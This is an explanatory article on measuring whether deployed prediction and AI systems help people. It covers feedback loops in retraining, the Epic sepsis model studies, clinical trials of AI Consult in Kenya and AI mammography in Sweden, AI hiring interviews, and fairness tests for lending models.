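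Perfect calibration also doesn't show that a model is helping. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it did not change anyone's treatment or the changed treatment made no difference. A well-calibrated tool can stay that way because everyone ignores it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a large pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored software that recommended programmes for jobseekers.

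### Where repeated retraining ends up

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general problem its name and its mathematics. Let θ (theta) stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Ordinary machine learning assumes that people's data and outcomes come from one fixed distribution. In performative prediction they come from D(θ), a distribution that depends on which model the organisation is using. If ℓ is the loss, a measure of prediction error, then retraining on the latest data means choosing

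θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(X, Y; θ) over D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that its own use produces gives the same model. It has the lowest error on that data, so the organisation has no reason to change it to improve accuracy.

Suppose a lender charges more interest when it predicts more risk, and the higher payments push some borrowers into default. In one group, the default rate is 5% plus half of the rate the lender predicted. If the lender starts by predicting 6%, it sees 8% default. It retrains, predicts 8% and sees 9%, then predicts 9% and sees 9.5%. The predictions settle at 10%, and 10% of borrowers default. The model is now perfectly calibrated, but the interest the lender charges because of its predictions causes half of those defaults.

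Retraining settles down here because each extra point of predicted risk adds only half a point of actual default. If it added 1.2 points, each round would push the prediction higher. The general condition in Perdomo and colleagues is

εβ/γ < 1

where ε (epsilon) measures how far the data shift when the model changes, β (beta) how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the loss, and γ (gamma) how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Put roughly, retraining converges if people's outcomes respond weakly enough to the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, describe similar results for several competing decision-makers and for people who lose trust in a model after it makes mistakes.

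A hard cut-off can violate the condition, because a tiny change in a score can change whether someone is treated. The hospital with the 20% cut-off has no stable point, because any prediction above 20% leads to treatment and a true rate of 15%, while any prediction below 20% leads to no treatment and a true rate of 30%.

Stability also doesn't mean that people are better off. Suppose the cancer centre gives radiotherapy to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is above 30%. For patients with fast-growing tumours, a model that predicts 40% is stable, because they get treatment and 40% survive. A model that predicts 20% is also stable, because they get no treatment and 20% survive. Retraining would preserve whichever model the centre started with.

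The more harmful model also has the smaller prediction error. Its average squared error for these patients is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, versus 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the other model, because a death that is closer to certain is easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which retraining reaches a stable point with nearly the lowest possible loss. But that loss measures prediction error, and in this example the lowest possible error comes with more deaths.

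The framework also does not include the option of using no model. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) point out in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* that it therefore cannot define the effect of introducing one. They consider a different target, the outcome a person would have had without the model. With that target, the prediction for the hospital's flagged patients would stay at 30% however many of them staff saved. The model would look inaccurate when checked against actual outcomes, but it would still identify the people who need help.

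All of this assumes that the organisation sees everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* covers lenders that retrain only on the people they accepted, and proves that they can end up arbitrarily far from the stable model they would have reached with full data. The proof uses the toy case mentioned earlier, with two types of applicant who would all repay. The model has one parameter, θ, which ranges from 0 to a maximum B, and it scores the first type θ and the second type −θ. Since 90% of applicants are the second type, the best value with full data is 0. But a lender that starts anywhere above 0 accepts only the first type, sees that they all repay, and retrains to θ = B, however large B is.

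Applicants in this example do not respond to the model, so the missing outcomes cause the whole failure. The case is extreme because a model this simple cannot give both types a high score. The paper also simulates a lending market over 400 rounds of retraining. A method that allowed for the worst plausible repayment by refused applicants ended closer to the stable model than training on accepted applicants did. Reusing data from earlier rounds barely helped. The more successful method requires knowing how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants, which a lender with a fixed cut-off cannot learn from accepted applicants alone. In one experiment, the researchers estimated this from a small set of applicants accepted at random.

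### Two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model

A model's inputs can also reflect clinicians' actions. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, a model that uses antibiotic orders as an input will raise the patient's score. The score is then right, but the doctor already suspected sepsis. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, used antibiotic orders this way.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level they tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

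Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then asked how much of the model's accuracy came from predictions made after clinicians had acted. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital between 2018 and 2020, and took the order of a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids as a sign that somebody suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal definition. They scored each stay by its highest prediction before a given moment:

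| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered a test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

So the same model on the same patients was either very good or no better than chance, depending on when the researchers stopped counting.

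Part of the drop comes from having less information earlier in a stay. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no data on clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than the Epic model's. This suggests the Epic model relied on clinicians' suspicions, though some of its decline would have happened anyway. The study covers one hospital, and a lactate test does not always mean a doctor suspects sepsis.

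Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, its inputs still include medication and procedures, so the timing of clinicians' orders matters. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

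The second version does much better on the test that the first one failed. In their study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the definition of sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90. The first version, running silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the easier test of predicting sepsis before patients met the definition.

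However, the new version's alerts were live during the study, which could have inflated these results. As in the Boston study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both for a patient who would otherwise have had neither, and that patient would then count as a sepsis case the model had predicted.

Wong and colleagues raise this problem and give two reasons to think it was small. Recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, and the sites had only swapped one source of alerts for another. I find this only partly reassuring, because the earlier rates came from years when the old version was also sending alerts, so both sets of records could contain extra cases.

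Tuttle and colleagues avoided that problem because their model ran silently. Their AUC of 0.86 per stay is within the range from the live sites, which suggests that live alerts did not create most of the new version's apparent accuracy. But they did not separate predictions made before clinicians' first orders from later ones, so they did not control for what clinicians already knew. The other study did, but it did not control for what the alerts made clinicians do.

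### Monitoring a model that people act on

The cleanest remedy is a held-out group, a random set of people for whom the organisation records the model's output but shows it to nobody. Suppose the hospital hides the alert for 200 of its 1,000 flagged patients. If 60 of them deteriorate, it can estimate the true precision at 30%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. (The held-out patients also form a small randomised trial of the alert.)

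About 30 more patients deteriorate than if staff had seen every alert. Holding out only 50 people would reduce that number to about seven or eight, but the margin of error would double to about 13 points. Ansari and colleagues argue that the ethical objection grows stronger once clinicians rely on a tool and it becomes part of standard care. For this reason, the sites in the four-system study could not run both versions of the sepsis model silently. A silent period before launch is easier to justify, but its results become outdated as patients and treatments change.

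A held-out group also has to stay unaffected by the predictions shown for everyone else. If nurses learn from the alerts which patterns to worry about, they will start treating similar patients whose alerts are hidden, and the alert will again look less accurate than it is. In other fields, hiding the output may have few drawbacks. The employer in the earlier example could stop showing hiring scores to managers, and a lender could charge a random group of borrowers its standard rate to see how many defaults its higher rates cause.

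Another approach leaves every alert on and adjusts for treatment statistically. Simply adding treatment as an input to the model often fails, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients. Treatment may therefore be associated with worse outcomes in the raw data, leading the model to predict a higher risk for patients whom treatment has made safer.

Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how much extra treatment the alerts caused and how much good it did. Their correction for precision is

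true precision = measured precision − CE(M) / P(A)

where P(A) is the share of patients with an alert and CE(M) is the model's causal effect on the rate of bad outcomes among all patients. They calculate CE(M) by multiplying the share of patients treated by the average effect of treatment on them, after launch and before it, and subtracting the earlier figure from the later one. In the hospital example, nobody gave the treatment before launch. After launch, 10% of patients received it and their average risk fell by 15 percentage points, so CE(M) is −1.5 points. Dividing by the 10% with alerts gives −15 points, and the corrected precision is 15% + 15% = 30%.

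The alert's estimated precision depends heavily on the estimated benefit of treatment. If the hospital thought treatment cut risk by 10 points instead of 15, it would put the precision at 25%. To estimate the benefit correctly from ordinary records, the hospital must know everything that influenced both who got treatment and how they fared, and no test can confirm that it does. Ansari and colleagues reply that the effect of a treatment does not depend on the model and often changes little, so a hospital may need to estimate it only once.

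In their simulations, alerts raised the share of patients treated by up to 16 percentage points. At the 16-point increase, measured precision was off by about 65% and measured sensitivity by about 40%, while the corrected figures stayed close to the true values. The method has not yet been shown to work on a live system, and it covers only tools that make one prediction per patient and influence care only through alerts. This excludes the Epic model, which scores each patient repeatedly.

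Developers can also build treatment into the prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends models that estimate a patient's outcome under a stated treatment, such as a 30% risk without a drug and 15% with it. Retraining such a model on treated patients would not make it underestimate the risk for untreated ones. Ideally, the training data come from randomised trials. With ordinary records, developers face the same problem: they have to separate the effect of treatment from the reasons doctors chose it.

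Kamran and colleagues used the remaining remedy, which is to count only predictions made before anyone acted. This requires no held-out patients or estimate of how well treatment works, but it does require records of when someone first acted. Those records don't show when a doctor is worried about a patient but has not yet ordered anything. The remedy also solves only part of the problem. If an alert appears at 10:00, a nurse responds at 10:30 and the patient never develops sepsis, the prediction is included because it came before any action, and it counts as a false alarm even if the response prevented the sepsis.

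## Testing whether the AI caused the outcome

Even complete outcome records do not show whether a system helped, because they cannot include what would have happened without it. Suppose a hospital turns on a sepsis alert in January, and the death rate among its sepsis patients falls from 10% to 8% over the year. The cause may have been a milder flu season or additional nurses. If the hospital bought the alert after an unusually bad year, deaths would probably have fallen anyway. The alert can also lower the death rate by changing who is diagnosed with sepsis. If 100 of 1,000 sepsis patients died the year before, and the alert leads doctors to diagnose another 250 mild cases they would have missed, the rate drops to 100 in 1,250, or 8%, even if the alert saved nobody.

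New systems also tend to arrive with other reforms. Liu and colleagues give the example of New Jersey, where pretrial detention fell sharply after the state introduced a risk-assessment algorithm in 2017. The state was also moving away from cash bail at the time, so nobody can credit the whole fall to the algorithm.

The effect of a system is the difference between the outcomes of the same population with it and without it. If Y₁ is the outcome a person would have if the organisation used the system, and Y₀ the outcome if it did not, then

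effect = E[Y₁] − E[Y₀]

Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without the AI, so every design below uses a second group to estimate the missing outcome. "Without the AI" means whatever the organisation would otherwise do, such as relying on a judge's discretion or a fixed list of priorities.

Tests should cover the model together with the people who use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A test of the model by itself would have suggested a large benefit that the doctors did not get. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the same gap can occur with a newer model.

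### Four ways to build a comparison

The most direct design is to randomise people. A lender could use a coin toss to decide whether its old or new model assesses each applicant. With enough applicants, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded. The analyst has to count everyone in the group they were assigned to, even those who never used the system. In *Better Together* (2025), an experiment on AI interviews, researchers invited 4,323 job applicants to a 30-to-40-minute interview, and only 1,108 completed it. Those who did were probably keener on the job, so comparing them with everyone else would mix the effect of the interview with that of their keenness.

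Randomising people also takes large numbers when the outcome is rare. A common rule of thumb for the size of each group is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average rate of the outcome and d is the difference to detect. This gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. To detect a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%, a hospital would need about 13,800 patients in each group.

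As with held-out groups, the comparison fails if nurses who see some patients' alerts start treating the others differently. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole clinics, wards or teams. However, patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. With m patients per clinician and a correlation of ρ (rho) between their outcomes, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients as one that randomises patients individually. With 94 patients per clinician, even a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the number needed. If there are only a few clinics, one unusually good clinic can skew the result, however many patients are included.

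Staged rollout suits an organisation that intends to give everyone the system eventually. Sites start using the system one after another in random order, and those still waiting show what would have happened without it. Suppose deaths fall from 10% to 8% at a hospital that has just started using an alert, and from 10% to 9% over the same months at one still waiting. The estimated effect is a fall of one percentage point, half of what a before-and-after comparison at the first hospital would give. A stroke trial that Sánchez describes used this design in four hospitals. The comparison is biased if the most enthusiastic sites go first. The design is also poor at measuring slow effects, because no comparison group remains once the last site starts using the system.

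An organisation that will not randomise at all may still be able to measure the effect of its decisions if it uses a score cut-off. If a lender refuses everyone with a predicted default risk above 10%, applicants at 9.9% and 10.1% are nearly identical, but only the first gets a loan. A sudden jump in later outcomes at 10% is probably due to the loan. The comparison needs many applicants near the cut-off, and it fails if loan officers can adjust a favoured applicant's score to get them approved, or if something else, such as a fee, changes at the same score.

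A cut-off study measures the effect of the decision on people near the line, but not the effect of having the model, because the model scored people on both sides. The same limit can apply to a randomised trial. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, researchers randomly offered an MRI scan to some of the women whose mammograms looked clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. The trial will show whether the scan helps women whom the AI selects, but not the effect of using the AI, because it has no group screened without it.

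### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but can overrule. Between January and April 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians who had the tool with 18,990 visits to 49 who did not. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff were co-authors.

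A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, graded the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The reduction in treatment errors equals one fewer error in every 14 visits.

The physicians graded written notes, though, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. By the end, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore come from better record-keeping. Grading was also difficult, and when two physicians graded the same visit, their agreement on whether there was an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

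The result depended heavily on how Penda managed its staff. In the first month, clinicians had training but little follow-up, and treatment errors were only 4% lower, which could have been chance. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues on resolving red warnings. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the group where the tool ran silently. The 13% reduction therefore came from the tool and the coaching together, and a clinic that installed only the software should expect a smaller one.

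Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, but about 60% had no follow-up data. Among those it reached, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. By the rule of thumb above, detecting a difference that small would take about 25,000 patients in each group, and the study had fewer than 8,000.

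There was also little room for patients' outcomes to improve. The published figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet nearly 96% of the patients who answered the phone felt better. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. Some errors may even please patients, since those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%).

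Staff reported one death in each group, and the tool had raised red warnings in both cases. In the group without access, a young adult had chest pain and a fast pulse, and the clinician could not see the warnings. In the AI group, an infant had low oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warnings. Two deaths are far too few to compare the groups, but the first case shows that withholding a tool for a comparison can keep clinicians from seeing warnings about patients who later die.

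*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in 2026, reports a second trial, which was designed to measure patient outcomes and began four days after the first study ended. Researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Outcomes were available for 96% of patients, a much higher share than the phone calls had captured.

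Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. At a failure rate of 2%, that range is equivalent to between about nine fewer and two more failures per 1,000 patients. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool while the adjusted odds were lower. The researchers concluded that the tool was safe, that it did not reduce treatment failure, and that any benefit is probably modest.

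The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that clinicians' decisions improved, as they did in the first study. The medical news service ReachMD also reports lower antibiotic-related costs. Fewer unnecessary antibiotics would be a benefit that a count of treatment failures would mostly miss.

Fourteen days may also be too short for some harms to appear. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who, thanks to AI Consult, listened to an infant's chest and heard signs of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. If she had sent the child home, the harm might have taken months or years to appear. But one case cannot show how often the tool helps, or how often it leads clinicians to refer healthy children to specialists.

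### Breast screening and the cancers it missed

The MASAI trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, followed its participants for longer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to a system in which AI sorted the scans for reading by one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists still read every scan, so the trial tested them and the AI together.

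Sánchez reports that in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the detection rate was 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. In the full trial, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, a statistically significant increase of 29%, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

Finding more cancers does not always help women, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without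 it.

The researchers designed the trial to test for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading passed, because 1.18 is below 1.20. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. By the rule of thumb, confirming a difference as small as 0.21 per 1,000 would take about 600,000 women in each group, and MASAI had about 53,000. Even a result that was merely no worse would be useful, because with AI support the radiologists did little more than half of the reading.

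Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, which sounds like firmer evidence of benefit. But the trial's sensitivity is, in effect, the cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 women, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%, so most of the rise comes from finding more cancers. Sensitivity would have risen just as much if some of those cancers were harmless. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by about 0.2 per 1,000. The other 1.2 might have been found at a later screening, when some would have been harder to treat, or might never have caused harm.

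Gommers and colleagues report an encouraging sign that the extra detections mattered. The AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the other group, and 38 larger or more advanced tumours, compared with 48. They present these counts as descriptive because the trial was not designed to test them. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

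### AI job interviews, from application to the first month of work

The clearest effect on people's lives comes from hiring. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standard test. The main comparison leaves out the applicants who had a choice:

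| | AI interview | Human interview |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 40,103 | 13,557 |
| Received an offer | 3,904 (9.7%) | 1,179 (8.7%) |
| Started the job | 2,653 (6.6%) | 763 (5.6%) |
| Still employed after a month | 2,172 (5.4%) | 626 (4.6%) |
| Share of starters still employed | 81.9% | 82.0% |

Applicants assigned to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to be employed a month later. These figures count everyone assigned to the AI, including the 5% who refused to talk to it and the 7% whose interview broke down. Nearly half of the firm's own recruiters had predicted worse retention, and only 13% had predicted better.

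The last row, derived from the published counts, helps explain the gain. Once people had started work, they were equally likely to stay whichever interview they had. More applicants were employed at one month because more got offers and more of those with offers started work. The extra recruits were no quicker to leave, which they might have been if recruiters had simply lowered their standards, but these figures don't show that the AI found more loyal workers.

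The reason recruiters made more offers is less clear. Jabarian and Henkel found that the AI covered at least ten topics in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter of the human ones. However, using the AI also separated interviewing from judging. Recruiters in the human group judged applicants they had interviewed themselves, while those in the AI group judged interviews they knew an AI had conducted. Some of the extra offers may come from that separation, which a firm could also achieve by having one recruiter interview and another decide.

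Among applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who picked a human. If the firm had let everyone choose instead of randomising, the AI would have seemed to produce weaker candidates. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes later work that uses this group to model what happens when employers treat the choice as information about the applicant. In the model, stronger applicants gain and weaker ones lose, which an average benefit can hide.

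One month is a short time in call centres, where, by one American estimate, up to 60% of workers leave each year. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in the revised paper that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, notes that only some of the recruits had performance records, which makes this result weaker than those for offers and retention. The data came from the firm, and Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study.

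### Where better decisions reached people

The next table compares each study's size with the size it would need, by the rule of thumb, to detect a true difference as large as the one it observed. For the second Kenyan trial, the table uses the adjusted 23% reduction. The required sizes for the Kenyan trials are too low because they don't account for the similarity between patients of the same clinician.

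| Study | Earlier step | Outcome with AI and without | Needed per group | Had per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, first study | 13% fewer treatment errors | Not feeling better: 3.8% and 4.3% | 25,000 | 7,300–7,900 |
| Kenya, second trial | Better clinical decisions | Treatment failure: 2.2% and 2.0% | 13,000 | 4,700 |
| MASAI | 29% more cancers found | Interval cancers: 0.155% and 0.176% | 600,000 | 53,000 |
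| AI interviews | 12% more offers | Employed at one month: 5.4% and 4.6% | 12,000 | 13,600 and 40,100 |

Only the hiring experiment was large enough to show that a better result at the earlier step also improved outcomes for people. This was also the easiest link to show, because nobody can start a job without an offer, so extra offers lead almost directly to extra jobs. In medicine, a patient can recover despite a wrong prescription, and a woman may gain nothing from an earlier diagnosis. The Kenyan results rule out a large effect of AI Consult on treatment failure within two weeks, though they do not show that it is useless to patients. They are also a good reason to distrust any estimate of lives improved that is calculated from errors avoided.

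### What a lending trial would need

Lenders often test new models by the profit they bring in. The best-known experiment that followed borrowers instead predates today's AI. In *Expanding Credit Access* (2010), the economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman worked with a South African lender that charged about 200% interest a year. They randomly picked some applicants the lender had narrowly refused and gave them a second chance at a loan. Six to twelve months later, these applicants were more likely than the others to have a job and less likely to have gone hungry, but they also reported more stress.

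That experiment measured what a loan did for people close to the cut-off, but not whether one scoring model serves applicants better than another. To test that, a lender would have to randomise which model scores each applicant and follow everyone who applied, including those it refused. Refused applicants have no loan from the lender to repay, so the main outcome could be serious arrears on any debt, which a credit bureau records for accepted and refused applicants alike. A survey could add income and hardship.

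The same records would make a cut-off study possible. For example, LendingClub required a minimum score of 660 in 2012, so a researcher could compare applicants just above and just below that cut-off. Suppose approvals jump from zero to 20% at 660, and later arrears rise from 10% to 11%. Only a fifth of the applicants just above the cut-off got a loan, so the loans raised those borrowers' risk of arrears by about 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 percentage points. LendingClub's published files have no later credit records for the applicants it refused, so researchers cannot use them for this comparison.

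A trial comparing two models would need many applicants, because the models usually agree. If they reach different decisions on only 10% of applicants, and the new model cuts arrears among those people from 20% to 15%, the rate for all applicants falls by half a percentage point. With overall arrears of about 10%, the lender would need about 56,000 applicants in each group to detect that. The lender could instead run both models on every applicant and, where they disagree, choose at random which decision to follow. It would then need about 900 people in each group, whom it could find by scoring roughly 18,000 applicants.

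## Comparing outcomes between groups of people

A system can improve outcomes on average and still make them worse for one group. If a lender's new model cut arrears by half a percentage point overall, arrears among its older borrowers could still have risen. To find out, the lender has to compare groups. That is difficult, because groups of applicants often differ in risk before any model scores them. Analysts mostly use one of these tests:

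| Test | What it compares | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | Rates of favourable decisions | Decisions and each person's group | Ignores real differences in risk or skill |
| Regression adjusted for risk | Decisions about people with similar files | The same, plus everything the decision-maker knew | Cannot detect errors built into a model that ignores race and sex |
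| Outcome test | Results after the decision, such as profit per loan | Outcomes and each person's group | Leaves out people who were turned down |

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The adverse impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by a reference group's rate. If a lender approves 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and a low ratio does not prove discrimination.

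The ratio is popular partly because it needs no outcome data. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) points out that once a model is in use, anyone with the decisions and the applicants' demographics can calculate selection rates without waiting to see who repays.

The 0.8 threshold does not account for sample size. An employer that hires 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men has a ratio of 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. A company that hires 17,000 of 100,000 women and 20,000 of 100,000 men passes with a ratio of 0.85, although chance could not plausibly explain the gap. A process with several stages can also pass at every stage and fail overall. For example, three stages with a ratio of 0.85 each give an overall ratio of 0.85³, or about 0.61.

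The result also depends on whether the analyst compares approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 95% of one group and 98% of another, the approval rates are nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.97, but the lender refuses the first group two and a half times as often.

### Adjusting for risk

A low ratio may reflect real differences between applicants. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants with steady jobs and 40% of those without, whatever their sex. If 75% of the men and 50% of the women have steady jobs, it will approve 70% of men and 60% of women. A regression can separate the effect of the job from the effect of sex:

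log-odds of approval = α + β × group + γ × X

Here X is the applicant's other information, and β is the difference between groups that remains after accounting for X. In this example, β is zero if X includes employment. An analyst without the employment data would find a gap and might call it discrimination.

An analysis that leaves out some of the variables a lender uses can make discrimination look larger or smaller than it is. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* why this problem is worse with online lenders, whose models may use thousands of proprietary variables.

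Controlling for every variable the model uses can hide bias. If a model does not use sex, it gives a man and a woman with identical files the same result, so β will be zero even if the model consistently overestimates women's risk. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a biased health algorithm that did not use race, so a regression on all of its inputs would have shown no racial bias.

### Why default rates mislead

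The economist Gary Becker proposed judging lenders by how their loans turn out. If a lender holds one group to a stricter standard, the people it accepts from that group should be better borrowers than the others it accepts. The obvious check, comparing default rates, can suggest discrimination where there is none.

Suppose a lender estimates every applicant's risk of default perfectly and approves everyone below 10%. In Group A, half of the approved borrowers have a 2% risk and half have an 8% risk, so 5% default. In Group B, all the approved borrowers have an 8% risk, so 8% default. The lender used the same cut-off for both groups, but the default rates make it look more lenient with Group B. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. It arises because the default rate is an average over everyone the lender approved, not just those near the cut-off.

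Two groups can also have equal default rates when the lender holds them to different standards. Suppose the lender accepts applicants with a default risk of up to 15% in Group A but only up to 10% in Group B. If three-quarters of Group A's borrowers have a 2% risk and the rest have a 14% risk, then 5% default. If all of Group B's borrowers have a 5% risk, 5% of them default too. Yet the lender would accept an applicant with a 12% risk from Group A and refuse one with the same risk from Group B.

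Profit is a better measure when the lender sets its prices by risk. Take one-year loans on which defaulters repay nothing, and a lender that wants an expected return of 5%. If p is the chance of default and r the interest rate, it sets r so that

(1 + r)(1 − p) = 1.05

Suppose borrowers in Group A have a 2% risk of default and pay 7.1% interest, while those in Group B have an 8% risk and pay 14.1%. The lender earns 5% on both groups after defaults, so they are equally profitable despite their different default rates. If the lender's model wrongly puts Group B's risk at 6%, the lender charges them 11.7% and earns only 2.8%. The low return shows that it charged Group B too little for their risk. An unusually high return would suggest that it had charged too much.

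This reasoning applies only when prices vary with risk. For yes-or-no decisions, Johann Gaebler and Sharad Goel suggested in 2025 looking at approval and repayment rates together. If a lender approves one group less often, and its approved borrowers from that group repay more often, it has probably held that group to a higher standard. Their result depends on a condition about how risk is distributed in each group, and the test is inconclusive when one group has both lower approval and lower repayment rates.

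### An audit of 79,251 personal loans

Coots and colleagues used a profit test on loans from a large US online lending platform, which approves and prices its loans without human involvement. The platform gave them repayment records for 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019, along with all the variables its risk model used. They pooled each group's loans and calculated the annual return r that solves

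total lent = Σ cₜ / (1 + r)^(t/12)

where cₜ is the amount the group repaid in month t.

| Group | Share of loans | Average interest rate (APR) | Default rate | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 48.0% | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 18.9% | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 6.1% | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 10.4% | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 39.6% | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
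| Men | 43.4% | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

The returns suggest that the lender charged Black borrowers too little for their risk, even though they paid 0.8 percentage points more interest than white borrowers on average. Comparing interest rates alone would suggest that the lender disadvantaged Black borrowers. The lender also charged women too much relative to men, a gap of about $8 a year on every $1,000 owed. That is modest for one borrower but adds up over tens of thousands of loans.

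Default rates are a poor way to compare outcomes between groups of borrowers. For example, the lender's Hispanic borrowers defaulted more often than its white borrowers, but its returns on the two groups were similar because higher interest roughly covered the extra losses.

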